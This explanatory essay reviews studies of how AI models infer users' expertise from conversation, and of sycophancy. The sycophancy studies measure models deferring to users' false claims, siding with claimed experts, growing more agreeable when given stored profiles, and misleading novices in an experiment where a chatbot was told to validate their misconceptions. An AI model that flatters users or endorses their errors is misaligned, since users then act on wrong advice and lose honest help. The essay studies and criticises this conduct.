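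An assistant has text to judge from but no graded record. *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues, 2026) came closest to that situation. It collected the Google search histories of 316 adults, who also answered 36 general knowledge questions with four options each. For each question, a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, received relevant passages from web pages the person had visited and gave a probability to each option.

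The option the model rated most likely matched the person's choice 31% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But its log loss was 6.29, worse than the 1.39 it would have scored by giving each option a probability of 25%. It would have scored about the same 6.29 if it had given the person's actual answer a probability of 0.2% every time. The model had trained on correct answers, and it tended to give one option nearly all the probability, whatever the person was likely to choose. It also predicted whether people would answer correctly with only 54% accuracy, while a rule that always predicts a correct answer was 64% accurate.

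All of these models are much weaker than the best ones now available, so the results don't show how well current assistants would do. The studies also don't measure how well calibrated an assistant's estimates of its users' knowledge are in ordinary conversation, and no published study seems to. *Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) tested how consistently and accurately language models judge users' expertise, but the models answered with a level such as "novice" or "expert", not with a probability whose calibration one could check. *KnowSim* (2026) measures "information calibration", but uses the term to mean how well an assistant adapts what it says to what users already know.

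Training on true outcomes can improve calibration considerably. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) tested whether language models could predict what people on a Luxembourgish platform would like next. Training a small model on users' actual likes cut its ECE from 0.165 to 0.009. It also raised the model's AUC from 0.61 to 0.76, an improvement in ranking that rescaling the probabilities cannot produce. Platforms record likes automatically, but to train an assistant's estimates of knowledge this way, a developer would have to test many users on the subjects they had asked about.

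## Reading evidence of knowledge in ordinary conversation

A tutoring program produces labels as it marks each step of a student's work. To trace knowledge in a conversation, an assistant or its developer has to supply these labels by deciding which skills each message involves and whether the user showed them. It also helps to judge how hard those skills were to show.

Suppose the user with the slow query writes, "So the customer index doesn't help because I'm searching by date?" The user has correctly applied the idea of an index to their own table. This is good evidence of understanding if they worked it out alone, but if the assistant said the same thing in its last reply, they may only be rephrasing it, like a student answering a question whose wording gives the answer away.

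### Tracing knowledge through a lesson

Tutoring dialogues are the easier case, because the tutor keeps setting tasks. Scarlatos and colleagues built a method for them called LLMKT, which has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a whole dialogue, summarizes each turn, and marks each student reply right, wrong or not applicable.
2. In a separate pass, GPT-4o chooses the skills that each turn involves from the Common Core, a set of American school standards. It picks from 11 broad areas of mathematics, then from topics within those areas, then from individual standards within those topics.
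3. A smaller language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the dialogue up to the tutor's latest question. For each skill the question involves, it judges whether the student has mastered the skill, and the probability it gives to "True" rather than "False" is the estimate of mastery.
4. The average of these estimates is the predicted chance of a right reply. Training adjusts the smaller model so that its predictions fit GPT-4o's marks.

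Averaging the estimates for each skill lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. With estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 for two skills, the predicted chance of a correct reply is 70%. Multiplying the estimates treats both skills as necessary and gives 45%. Scarlatos and colleagues found that averaging predicted better.

They tested the method on two collections of mathematics dialogues:

| | CoMTA | MathDial |
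|---|---|---|
| Students | People using Khan Academy's AI tutor | Simulated by GPT-3.5 |
| Tutors | GPT-4 | Paid crowd workers |
| Dialogues | 153 | 2,823 |
| Replies marked right or wrong | 623 | 13,200 |
| AUC of BKT | 0.525 | 0.642 |
| AUC of DKT | 0.532 | 0.632 |
| AUC of LLMKT | 0.658 | 0.767 |

The older models were barely better than chance on CoMTA, where each of the 164 skills comes up in only about seven marked replies on average. LLMKT does better because it can use a skill's description even if the skill never appeared in training, but its accuracy on CoMTA was still only 58.0%, compared with 57.8% for always predicting the more common outcome. On MathDial, the figures were 68% and 53%. But GPT-3.5 played the students in MathDial and GPT-4o marked their replies, so the better result mostly shows that GPT-4o's marking of GPT-3.5 is fairly predictable.

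Three former mathematics teachers checked GPT-4o's labels for 166 turns in 30 of the CoMTA dialogues. They accepted 93% of the right-or-wrong marks and rated the choice of skills 3.3 out of 4 on average. The teachers could see GPT-4o's labels, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labeled the turns from scratch.

CoMTA includes a correct mark for the last reply in each dialogue. GPT-4o agreed with 76% of these marks overall and 83% in the teachers' 30 dialogues, where the teachers themselves agreed with 86%. Scarlatos and colleagues explain that the last reply is harder to mark because no later tutor message hints at whether it was right. An assistant faces the same difficulty whenever it judges a user's latest message, because no one has responded to it yet.

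One published example shows a problem with calling LLMKT's estimates "mastery". A tutor asks a student how to find a point on a line segment that is three times as far from one end as from the other. The student correctly works out the segment's length. The tutor then asks how to use that length, and the student wrongly divides it by three instead of four. LLMKT gave the first reply a 53% chance of being right and the second 33%, so it predicted the mistake. But right after the correct answer, its estimates for the two skills that both questions involved fell from 0.56 to 0.32 and from 0.62 to 0.35. Scarlatos and colleagues think the model detected that the second question was harder. That would justify predicting a lower chance of a right answer, but a harder question doesn't reduce the student's mastery.

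### Separating ability from difficulty

Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, estimate difficulty separately. A language model reads the original problem and the dialogue so far, and gives a score to each of two words, "GOOD" and "BAD", as a description of the student's ability. It then reads the tutor's next question as well and scores "HARD" and "EASY". The method combines the scores using a formula from item response theory:

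ability = score for GOOD − score for BAD

difficulty = score for HARD − score for EASY

chance of a right reply = σ(α × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ again converts a logit into a probability, and α, learned in training, sets how much the gap between ability and difficulty matters.

Predictions improved only slightly over LLMKT's. The AUC rose from 0.649 to 0.653 on real dialogues from the mathematics site Eedi, and from 0.760 to 0.766 on MathDial. The stronger argument for the method is that its estimates are easier to interpret. Its estimates of skill difficulty had a correlation of 0.37 with how often students got those skills wrong. For the three most common skills, its estimates of ability also rose steadily with practice, while LLMKT's estimates of mastery went up and down.

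However, the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. Both estimates draw on the dialogue so far, so the model could add the same amount to both at any turn without changing its predictions. This resembles the ambiguity in Bayesian knowledge tracing, where a higher estimate of initial knowledge can offset a lower estimate of guessing.

In Huang and colleagues' main example, a student gives five marked replies and gets four of them wrong, yet the student's estimated ability rises at every step, from 0.22 to 0.63. They interpret this as gradual learning with the tutor's help, which may be right. But the student was still making mistakes on questions that the model rated as easier than an earlier one, and nobody tested the student afterwards.

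### What an ordinary message can show

In an ordinary chat, nobody sets tasks, and users reveal what they know only incidentally. Each kind of evidence can mislead in both directions:

| Evidence | How a non-expert can look expert | How an expert can look like a beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Correct use of a concept | Repeats a colleague, a manual or the assistant's last reply | Has no reason to mention the concept |
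| Errors | Makes no claims, so gets nothing wrong | Writes in haste or has out-of-date knowledge |
| Kind of question | Passes on an advanced question from an assignment or a manager | Asks for a basic definition to check a detail or teach someone |
| Vocabulary | Copies terms without understanding them | Uses plain words |
| Typing behaviour | Types quickly and accurately about everything | Is tired, has an unfamiliar keyboard or finds typing painful |

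Correct use of a concept is the closest thing in conversation to a right answer in an exercise. It is the strongest evidence when the user draws a conclusion that the conversation did not supply. If the user with the slow query asked whether an index on both date and customer would also speed up a second report, they would have to be thinking about how indexes work. They could repeat the word "index" without thinking about that.

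An error can reveal knowledge as well as a gap. Someone who confuses a clustered index, which determines how a table's rows are stored, with a covering index, which contains every column a query needs, has probably read a fair amount about databases, since a complete beginner is unlikely to have heard of either. The assistant should therefore lower its estimate for the skill the user got wrong, but it may have reason to raise its estimate of their general level.

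The kind of question a user asks is weaker evidence, because it depends on what they need that day. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) describes a computer science student who asked an assistant for everything it knew about two scheduling methods. The student self-rated as an expert, but a language model given only the text rated them a novice, since a request for everything looks like a request for an overview.

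Researchers have measured vocabulary more than the other cues, and the differences they found are small. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 781 questions from intermediate users of a business software product with 417 from experts. The experts used nearly twice as many terms per question from the product's official dictionary, but the averages were only 0.19 for experts and 0.10 for intermediate users, so at least four in five expert questions contained no such term.

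If no question contained more than one term, a question with a term would multiply the odds that the user was an expert by about 1.9, and a question without one would multiply them by 0.9. The experts also wrote slightly longer sentences, at 11.0 words against 9.7. When GPT-4o rated the questions from 0 for novice to 2 for expert, the experts averaged only 0.53, about halfway between novice and intermediate, and the intermediate users averaged 0.43.

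In *RecQuest*, Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2025) found a similar pattern among people looking for products such as cameras and bicycles. They expected experts to mention technical features, such as disc brakes, and novices to describe what they wanted the product for, such as riding to work. Experts did mention more features (9.0 per conversation, against 6.8 for novices), but they also said more about intended use, so features made up 62.6% of the experts' descriptions and 59.8% of the novices'. By these figures, hearing one description of a feature rather than a use multiplies the odds that the speaker is an expert by only 1.05, whereas a right answer in the database course multiplied the odds by 3.2.

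Typing behaviour is available only to a system that records keystrokes. Park and colleagues found that people who rated themselves more expert typed technical terms faster and more evenly. But people's typing also differed significantly when they all copied the same paragraph, before any question of expertise arose. A model given only the typing data rated one self-described beginner in chemistry "proficient" because the student typed a question about spectroscopy smoothly. Park and colleagues warn that motor impairments and unfamiliar devices could bias such estimates, and that keystroke records may identify people.

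### When the words are not the user's own

All of these cues except typing assume that the user composed the message. Cao and Huang point out that anyone can paste a jargon-filled question from the web and appear to be an expert. Likewise, if a user asks one AI assistant to write a detailed request for another, the request's vocabulary and structure are poor evidence of what the user knows. The words around a pasted passage are often more informative. If a user writes "My manager sent me this, what does it mean?" above three paragraphs of database terminology, the question is better evidence of what they know than the terminology is.

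Cao and Huang's experiment shows how little a question alone indicates about the asker's expertise. They gave GPT-4o questions from two academic tests and asked it five times to judge the expertise of the person asking, choosing from five levels or "unknown". They scored agreement among the repeated judgments from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). With a simple prompt, agreement was 0.41 on one set of questions and 0.31 on the other. GPT-4o answered "unknown" 28% of the time on the first set and 83% on the second. Cao and Huang treat frequent "unknown" answers as a limitation, but they seem reasonable for an exam question with no other information about the person.

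A user may also be asking for someone else. A parent might type in a child's chemistry homework question, or a consultant might forward a client's question about a slow database. The message then reflects one person's knowledge, but the reply may have to suit another's. An assistant that treats "my client wants to know whether normalizing the table will help" as the consultant's own mistake may underestimate the consultant and write a reply the client can't use.

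Second-language writing can hide expertise. A Brazilian database administrator might write that "the bank is slow", because *banco*, the Portuguese word for "bank", is also often used as short for *banco de dados* ("database"). Short sentences, odd word choices and pauses while typing may come from writing in English rather than from not knowing the subject, and an assistant that mistakes them for ignorance may give less fluent writers worse answers. The studies provide little evidence on this problem. Kostric and colleagues recruited only people whose first or main language was English, and they list language proficiency among the factors they could not separate from expertise.

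### Expertise in real conversations

Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, examined 25,033 English-language conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label each user's expertise from the user's messages alone:

| Level | Users | Level the replies seemed to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 63.9% | 25.7% |
| Beginner | 12.6% | 14.7% |
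| Intermediate | 16.7% | 37.2% |
| Proficient | 5.2% | 21.3% |
| Expert | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Palta and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo read only Copilot's replies and judge how much expertise they assumed in the user. The replies seemed to assume more expertise than the user's label indicated in 57% of conversations and less in 4%. Satisfaction scores tended to be lower when the replies assumed too little, although this explained only 3% of the variation. The satisfaction scores were also estimated by a model, and Palta and colleagues stress that all their results are correlations.

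The labels describe how much expertise users displayed in a conversation, which may be much less than they had. Under the definitions GPT-4 Turbo received, an expert can "state accurate facts, provide relevant examples, and cite authoritative sources". People seldom do this when asking for help. A senior programmer who pastes in an error message and writes "fix this" shows almost no expertise and could easily count as a novice. If many experts received low labels for this reason, some of the replies that seemed to overestimate the user were pitched at the right level.

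Palta and colleagues had no test scores or other outside evidence of what users knew. To check the labels, three of them read a total of 150 conversations and sorted the users into three levels instead of five, because telling all five apart was too hard. They agreed with a three-level version of the classifier at least 70% of the time, but this is limited evidence that the labels were accurate. If the lowest of the three levels combined "novice" and "beginner", it covered 76.5% of users in the full data, so someone who put every user in that level would have agreed with the classifier about as often. The readers also had only the same text as GPT-4 Turbo, so they could not have noticed an expert who asked a simple question.

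### ExPerT and the value of ten earlier ratings

Park and colleagues asked 40 participants, mainly university students, to rate their own expertise on each chatbot query, from novice to expert, before sending it. Each participant spent 25 minutes using the chatbot to research a topic in chemistry, one in computer science and one in business. Together they produced 1,270 rated queries.

ExPerT gives GPT-4.1 the text of a query and a summary of how the person typed each word, including how long they held each key, the gaps between keys and how often they pressed backspace. ExPerT also provides ten other queries from the same person, with the person's ratings, and GPT-4.1 then predicts the rating for the new query. An error of 1 means a prediction is one level too high or too low.

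| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| All of a person's queries on a topic, with Palta and colleagues' prompt | 1.307 |
| The query and a personal profile | 1.251 |
| Traits inferred from earlier dialogues (the best existing method) | 1.162 |
| Always "novice" (calculated from the published ratings) | 0.947 |
| Typing data and ten rated examples | 0.790 |
| Text and ten rated examples | 0.488 |
| ExPerT: text, typing data and ten rated examples | 0.398 |

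Park and colleagues emphasize that ExPerT's error is 65.7% lower than that of the best existing method. But that method was worse than a rule that ignores the user completely. Participants rated themselves novices on 651 queries, beginners on 245, intermediate on 209, proficient on 120 and experts on 45. Always answering "novice" therefore gives an average error of:

(245 × 1 + 209 × 2 + 120 × 3 + 45 × 4) / 1,270 = 0.947

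ExPerT is still much better than this rule, but most of the improvement doesn't depend on typing data. Using the text with ten rated examples reduces the error to 0.488, and adding the typing data lowers it by a further 0.09 of a level.

Much of the predictions' accuracy probably comes from the ten examples. ExPerT instructs GPT-4.1 to infer the person's usual level from the examples, then normally adjust it by no more than one level for the current query. Each participant researched only three topics, so their ratings of other queries probably predict the next one well. ExPerT does not compare GPT-4.1 with a rule that repeats the person's most common rating on the same topic without reading the new query, so we can't tell how much reading the query improved the predictions. The predictions were worse when the examples came from other people, as they would have to for an assistant with a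 new user.

The study also did not include some of the hardest cases. Participants could not copy and paste, so nobody sent a paragraph someone else had written, and they usually asked about a topic the researchers had assigned rather than a problem of their own.

In a follow-up, 16 participants compared answers to 522 of their earlier queries. On a scale of 1 to 5, answers written for their self-rated level averaged 4.01, answers written for the level ExPerT predicted averaged 3.98, and ordinary answers averaged 3.59. Small prediction errors apparently made little difference to satisfaction, but the comparison did not include answers deliberately written for the wrong level. The adapted answers were also written using detailed instructions on how to explain things at each level, which may have improved them even when the level was wrong.

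### Self-ratings as a faulty yardstick

ExPerT's error measures how well it predicts people's ratings of their own expertise. A database administrator who compares themselves with their colleagues might choose "intermediate", while someone who has just finished an introductory course might choose "proficient". A model that learns to predict both ratings has learned something about modesty and confidence as well as databases. An assistant that relied on its predictions would explain too much to the administrator and too little to the newcomer.

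Park and colleagues found that self-ratings had some value. After finishing all three tasks, each participant took a nine-question quiz. Those who had called themselves novices on a topic averaged between 5.1 and 5.8, depending on the topic, while those who had called themselves proficient or expert averaged above 7. But these are group averages, some from small groups, and participants took the quiz after they had researched the answers.

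Kostric and colleagues tested participants' knowledge of one type of product, such as laptops or running shoes, before they chatted with a shopping assistant. Each participant judged 30 factual statements and said how sure they were. Participants' ratings of their own expertise were only weakly related to their test scores, and many who called themselves intermediate or expert did badly. The participants then had to identify a product from a story about someone who needed it, by chatting with an assistant that knew the answer. Self-described experts succeeded 36.4% of the time, compared with 44.4% for self-described novices. When the researchers grouped people by test score instead, experts succeeded 40.4% of the time, compared with 35.9% for novices.

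The paper puts too much weight on this reversal as evidence that people with little knowledge overestimate themselves. Each of the groups based on test scores had only about 100 people, so a gap of 4.5 percentage points could easily be chance. The larger gap between self-described experts and novices might also be chance. The weak relation between ratings and scores is a better reason to distrust the ratings.

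Kostric and colleagues then checked whether language models could work out people's test results from their 515 conversations. They called the lowest-scoring fifth "novices", the highest-scoring fifth "experts" and everyone else "intermediate". Some methods judged the whole conversation at once. Another method first picked out the technical phrases that the user had introduced, which avoids giving credit for repeating the assistant's words. Another updated its estimate after every message but could only raise it, so one phrase repeated from the assistant could inflate the estimate for the rest of the conversation.

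The most accurate model, trained on 310 of the conversations, was right 52.4% of the time. The best result without such training was 49.0%. Always answering "intermediate" would probably have been more accurate than any of the models, because the middle group should contain about 60% of participants, or somewhat fewer if many had tied scores. The paper doesn't make this comparison.

Accuracy is a harsh measure here, because a model can score well by ignoring the smaller groups. F1 combines the share of a group's members that a model identifies with the share of its guesses for that group that are correct. The best F1, averaged over the three groups with equal weight, was 0.38, compared with about 0.31 for random guessing. The conversations therefore seem to have contained some evidence of what people knew, but the models recovered little of it. GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3, the main models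 tested, are far behind the best models now available, which might recover more. Even those models would have only about ten user messages per conversation on average, and experts and novices described what they wanted in much the same way.

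## Claims of expertise and the risk of sycophancy

The wording of a message reveals little about what a user knows, so an assistant has good reason to take notice when a user says, "I'm a database administrator." But the statement is only evidence, and its weight depends on how often people with the skill make it compared with people without the skill.

Nobody has measured those rates, so the ones used here are invented. Suppose that 80% of users who know how indexes work say they do, and 30% of those who don't know also claim to. The claim then multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.30, or about 2.7, and raises an estimate of 0.50 to 0.73. One right answer in the database course counted slightly more, multiplying the odds by 3.2. A wrong answer there divided them by 14, so one clear mistake about indexes would lower the estimate from 0.73 to 0.16.

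The claim affects what the assistant should explain. At an estimate of 0.50, half of these users need an explanation of what an index does, and at 0.73 only about a quarter do. But a job title covers many skills, and each has its own pair of rates. A database administrator almost certainly knows what an index is but may never have used the newest features of a particular product. The same claim should therefore raise some estimates much more than others.

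Most people never mention their expertise. If only 8% of people who know about indexes claim expertise, and 3% of those who don't, the claim has the same weight as before, but its absence multiplies the odds by only 0.92/0.97. This lowers an estimate of 0.50 to 0.49, so the estimate for an expert should barely fall if they don't mention their job.

### Whether the user is right

The assistant calculates separately how likely the user's statements are to be true. Suppose the user says that adding an index will lock the orders table. Some database systems do this and others don't, so an assistant that doesn't know which system the user has might start by giving the statement a 50% chance of being true. The user also says that normalizing the table will put its newest rows first, which the assistant considers 0.1% likely.

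More invented rates are needed. Say that knowledgeable users would make a statement like this 60% of the time if it were true and 3% of the time if it were false, while other users would make it 40% and 20% of the time. If e is the probability that the user is knowledgeable, the statement multiplies the odds that it is true by:

(0.60e + 0.40(1 − e)) / (0.03e + 0.20(1 − e))

| | No claim of expertise (e = 0.50) | Claim of expertise (e = 0.73) | Proven expertise (e = 1) |
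|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the user's statement | 4.3 | 7.1 | 20 |
| "Adding an index will lock the table" | 81% | 88% | 95% |
| "Normalizing puts the newest rows first" | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2% |

The assistant should largely take the user's word about the lock, whether or not the user claims expertise. The statement about normalization is almost certainly false even if the user is a proven expert. It should also make the assistant doubt the claim of expertise, because knowledgeable people rarely say such things. With these rates, the estimated probability that the user is knowledgeable falls from 0.73 to 0.29.

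When a user claims expertise, an assistant can give the claim too much weight in estimating what the user knows, or it can defer to the user on a question about databases that it had good grounds to answer itself. Most experiments on sycophancy test only for the second mistake.

### Experiments that seem to disagree

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that users' claims of expertise made almost no difference to how often models agreed with their wrong answers. They gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and added a sentence in which the user favoured a wrong answer. The models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average. In other versions, the user also claimed to be a beginner, intermediate or advanced in some field, and the advanced users said they were professors, researchers or experts.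 For any one model, the three levels changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points.

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) tested three similarly sized models on questions from American medical licensing exams. Each question came with a hint that attributed a wrong answer to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The more senior the person, the more often the models followed the hint. With the physician's hint, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B.

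The size of those drops is unclear. The paper reports accuracy of roughly 60% without a hint, but it also reports testing only questions the models had answered correctly without one, so that accuracy should be 100%. The ranking of the four people doesn't depend on the baseline accuracy.

In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the effect depended on the model. Guo and colleagues first asked each question 50 or 100 times and measured how much a model's answers varied, using entropy:

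H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers that went to each option. H is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they split evenly between two options. The researchers then suggested a new, wrong option in one of three ways: neutrally, as the user's own belief, or as the view of an attending physician or a panel of senior economists.

Models generally switched more often when the suggestion came from the experts. On economics questions, expert backing made Mistral 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 more likely to switch even when their earlier answers had all agreed. It changed GPT-5.4's behaviour only where the model's earlier answers had varied, and it changed Olmo 3.1's behaviour in both cases.

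The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| | Wang and colleagues | Joswin and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the expertise | The user | Someone else | Someone else |
| When the opinion appears | Before the question | After the question | After the model has answered |
| Subject | 57 academic subjects | Medicine | Medicine, economics and business |
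| Questions counted | All | Those the model got right without a hint | All |
| Models | Seven with about 7 or 8 billion parameters | Three with 8 or 9 billion | Six with 24 to 70 billion, and GPT-5.4 |

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B appears in both of the first two studies. Third-person wording probably isn't either, because Wang and colleagues also described the expert as someone else, and Llama's internal representations of the three levels still looked similar. The change in wording lowered agreement by 13.6% on average.

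The labels may matter more. A board-certified physician has passed exams like the one in the question, while Wang and colleagues' labels were vaguer and sometimes ungrammatical, such as "As a Capable in Econometrics". But the designs differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them can't show which difference affected the results. Guo and colleagues describe their result as an effect of the user's perceived expertise, although the experts in their prompts were people other than the user. None of the three studies tested what happens when the user of a frontier model claims to be an expert.

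A user's tone can have a similar effect to a claim of expertise. *Ask Don't Tell*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, compared questions with statements of the same content on matters that have no clear right answer, such as hobbies and relationships. Sycophancy was near zero for questions and 24 percentage points higher for statements. Statements with "I am convinced" led to more sycophancy than those with "I believe". Having the model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

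### Deference as ordinary updating

People should change their minds when a reliable source contradicts them. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that a model agrees with a user's false claim when this generally useful process fails and the model gives the claim more weight than the evidence justifies. The more common view is that the model agrees to gain the user's approval.

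Researchers tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna, on questions the models could answer correctly. Each prompt endorsed a tempting wrong option, and the researchers varied who endorsed it. Experts, reference works and lookup tools changed the models' answers far more often than the user did. When a prompt stated how often a source had been right in the past, models followed more accurate sources more often. If the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source.

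The most direct test of approval-seeking varied whether the user or only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's false belief moved the models by about the same amount in both conditions, which is hard to explain if they were trying to please the user at that moment. But the result doesn't rule out a role for approval in training. A model that learned to agree because people rewarded agreement might keep agreeing when told that only the grader will see its answer. The models also followed the user more often than they followed a neutral third party, even though the user had no better evidence, so the updating account doesn't seem to explain all of the user's influence.

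Deferring is sometimes clearly correct. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to its own answer to a ten-option question and 5% to the option a source recommends. If the source is right with probability r and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong options, the recommendation multiplies the odds of that option against the model's own answer by 9r/(1 − r). The model should switch if this exceeds 90/5, or 18, which happens when the source is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the model started with 99% on its own answer and 0.5% on the other, it should switch only if the source is right more than about 96% of the time.

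These thresholds assume that the source has no tendency to choose that wrong option, but people make some mistakes much more often than others. If the source chooses that option in half of its errors, the first threshold rises from 67% to 90%. An expert's support for an answer is therefore weaker evidence when experts often choose that answer by mistake.

On economics questions, Guo and colleagues' models switched answers 10.1% of the time on average when their earlier answers had all agreed (zero entropy), and 37.6% of the time when they had varied. A rational model would show the same pattern, since evidence of a given strength can overturn a weak belief but not a strong one. Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy". That goes a little too far, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and an economist's disagreement would then be a good reason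 to reconsider.

The practical difficulty is that reducing deference to users can also make a model ignore better evidence. Shapira and colleagues counted how often models adopted a suggested answer, whether right or wrong:

| | Suggested by the user | Suggested by a source described as reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 seems much better in the first column alone, but it also rejected most suggestions from the apparently reliable source, even though the model had been wrong and the suggestion correct on half of the questions. Its caution may be partly justified, since anyone can claim that a textbook supports their answer. Still, neither model distinguished very sharply between the user and the better source.

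Telling the models not to defer to the user also made them defer less to other sources. To test whether the two kinds of deference share a mechanism, Shapira and colleagues took two small open models and, in each, set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that most supported sycophantic answers. Sycophancy fell and general performance hardly changed, but the models also accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources. This is good evidence of a partly shared mechanism in those two models, though larger ones may work differently.

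### Measuring the excess

To identify sycophancy, researchers need to separate warranted changes from unwarranted ones. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, define what they call pandering as a model's support for a factual claim following the user's apparent stance "beyond any new evidence the user has supplied". They wrote prompts about 349 propositions, with users who ranged from sceptical to convinced, and removed prompts that contained new evidence. Other language models estimated how strongly each user and each reply supported the proposition. For each proposition, Botas and colleagues fitted a line:

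logit(support in the reply) = α + β × logit(support in the user's message)

The Pander Score is the average β, multiplied by 100. Suppose one user seems 12% sure of a claim and another seems 88% sure, and a model would otherwise express 50% support for it. With a score of 28, the model's replies would express about 36% support to the first user and 64% to the second. With a score of zero, they would express 50% support to both.

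| Flagship model, August 2026 | Score in conversation | Score when given a task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

The second column covers requests that assume a claim whose truth matters. Botas and colleagues give the example of a doctor who says that a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for a report recommending discharge. All 18 models they tested pandered more when given a task. Changing the language models used as judges hardly affected the ranking, but it did change the scores. A model that rarely changes its position can also score well, because the test doesn't check whether it responds to good evidence.

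A claim of expertise is weak evidence, so an assistant should adjust its answer slightly in response. In the database example, the claim raised the weight of the user's statement from 4.3 to 7.1, which adds 0.5 on the logit scale. That change is warranted for both the statement about locks and the one about normalization. If adding "I'm a database administrator" to a message moved an assistant's answer by 2 logits, 1.5 of them would be excess. The 0.5 figure depends on invented rates, but a developer could measure real ones by testing people who claim expertise and people who don't.

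### Stored profiles

Many assistants keep a profile of each user from earlier conversations, and the profile may include a claim of expertise. An assistant should count that claim as evidence only once. If it treated the stored claim as new evidence in each of three conversations, it would multiply the odds by 2.7 three times and raise its estimate from 0.50 to 0.95. That would pass the Lisp tutor's mastery threshold even if the user had answered no questions.

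Profiles can also make a model more agreeable in general. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 students. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts were adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the poster had done anything wrong.

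| | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with past conversations | Change with a stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |

The students' profiles contained no evidence about who was at fault in these conflicts, so it is hard to defend the extra agreement as a response to evidence. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information. Unrelated conversations generated by a chatbot also raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three of the models. The researchers tested stored profiles only on personal advice, so the results don't show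 whether a model would accept a user's factual mistakes because a profile listed them as an expert.

### Novices who hold misconceptions

Agreement does the most harm when the user is wrong and doesn't know enough to notice. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning to fix two faulty programs, each with the help of a different chatbot. Both chatbots received a list of the student's apparent misconceptions. The researchers instructed one chatbot to validate the student's beliefs. The other, which received no such instruction, usually corrected the misconceptions.

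With the correcting chatbot, students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement in their program's performance. With the sycophantic one, they achieved 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement, and spent about 47% of their working time following unhelpful advice, compared with 3% with the correcting chatbot. One student spent several rounds of messages trying to get irrelevant code to run after the chatbot endorsed a mistaken idea, and later said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

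Students also answered a quiz about each program before and after using the chatbot. Only the correcting chatbot made them less confident in their mistaken beliefs. Yet the students rated the correcting and sycophantic chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 noticed no difference related to sycophancy. Several who got poor advice blamed the way they had phrased their questions.

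The experiment shows how sycophancy can affect novices, but it does not measure how often ordinary assistants are sycophantic. Bo and colleagues instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic and encouraged students to state their own theories first, which gave it more mistakes to endorse. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a confident tone as evidence of expertise, since a novice with a misconception can sound as sure as an expert. User ratings may also fail to reveal sycophancy.

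### Inflating the estimate of the user's ability

Sycophancy can also distort the assistant's estimate of what the user knows. Suppose the user with the slow query has used the word "index" correctly once and made one related mistake, then writes, "I think I've really got the hang of indexes now, don't you?" An assistant that replies "You clearly have a strong grasp of this" overstates the evidence about the user, even though it says nothing false about databases. If it then stops explaining indexes, the user also loses that help.

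Researchers have paid little attention to the subtler form of sycophancy, in which a model lowers its standards or adapts its feedback in a way that implies the user is competent. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found only one that covered this form. By comparison, 44 covered open agreement with a user's factual errors, and 12 covered open praise of a user's abilities, character or work.

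They also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, but language conveying deference to the user averaged only 0.21. The low rating is understandable, because politeness and real respect for an expert can look the same. For an assistant that adapts its explanations, though, silently overestimating what the user knows may do more harm than a compliment.

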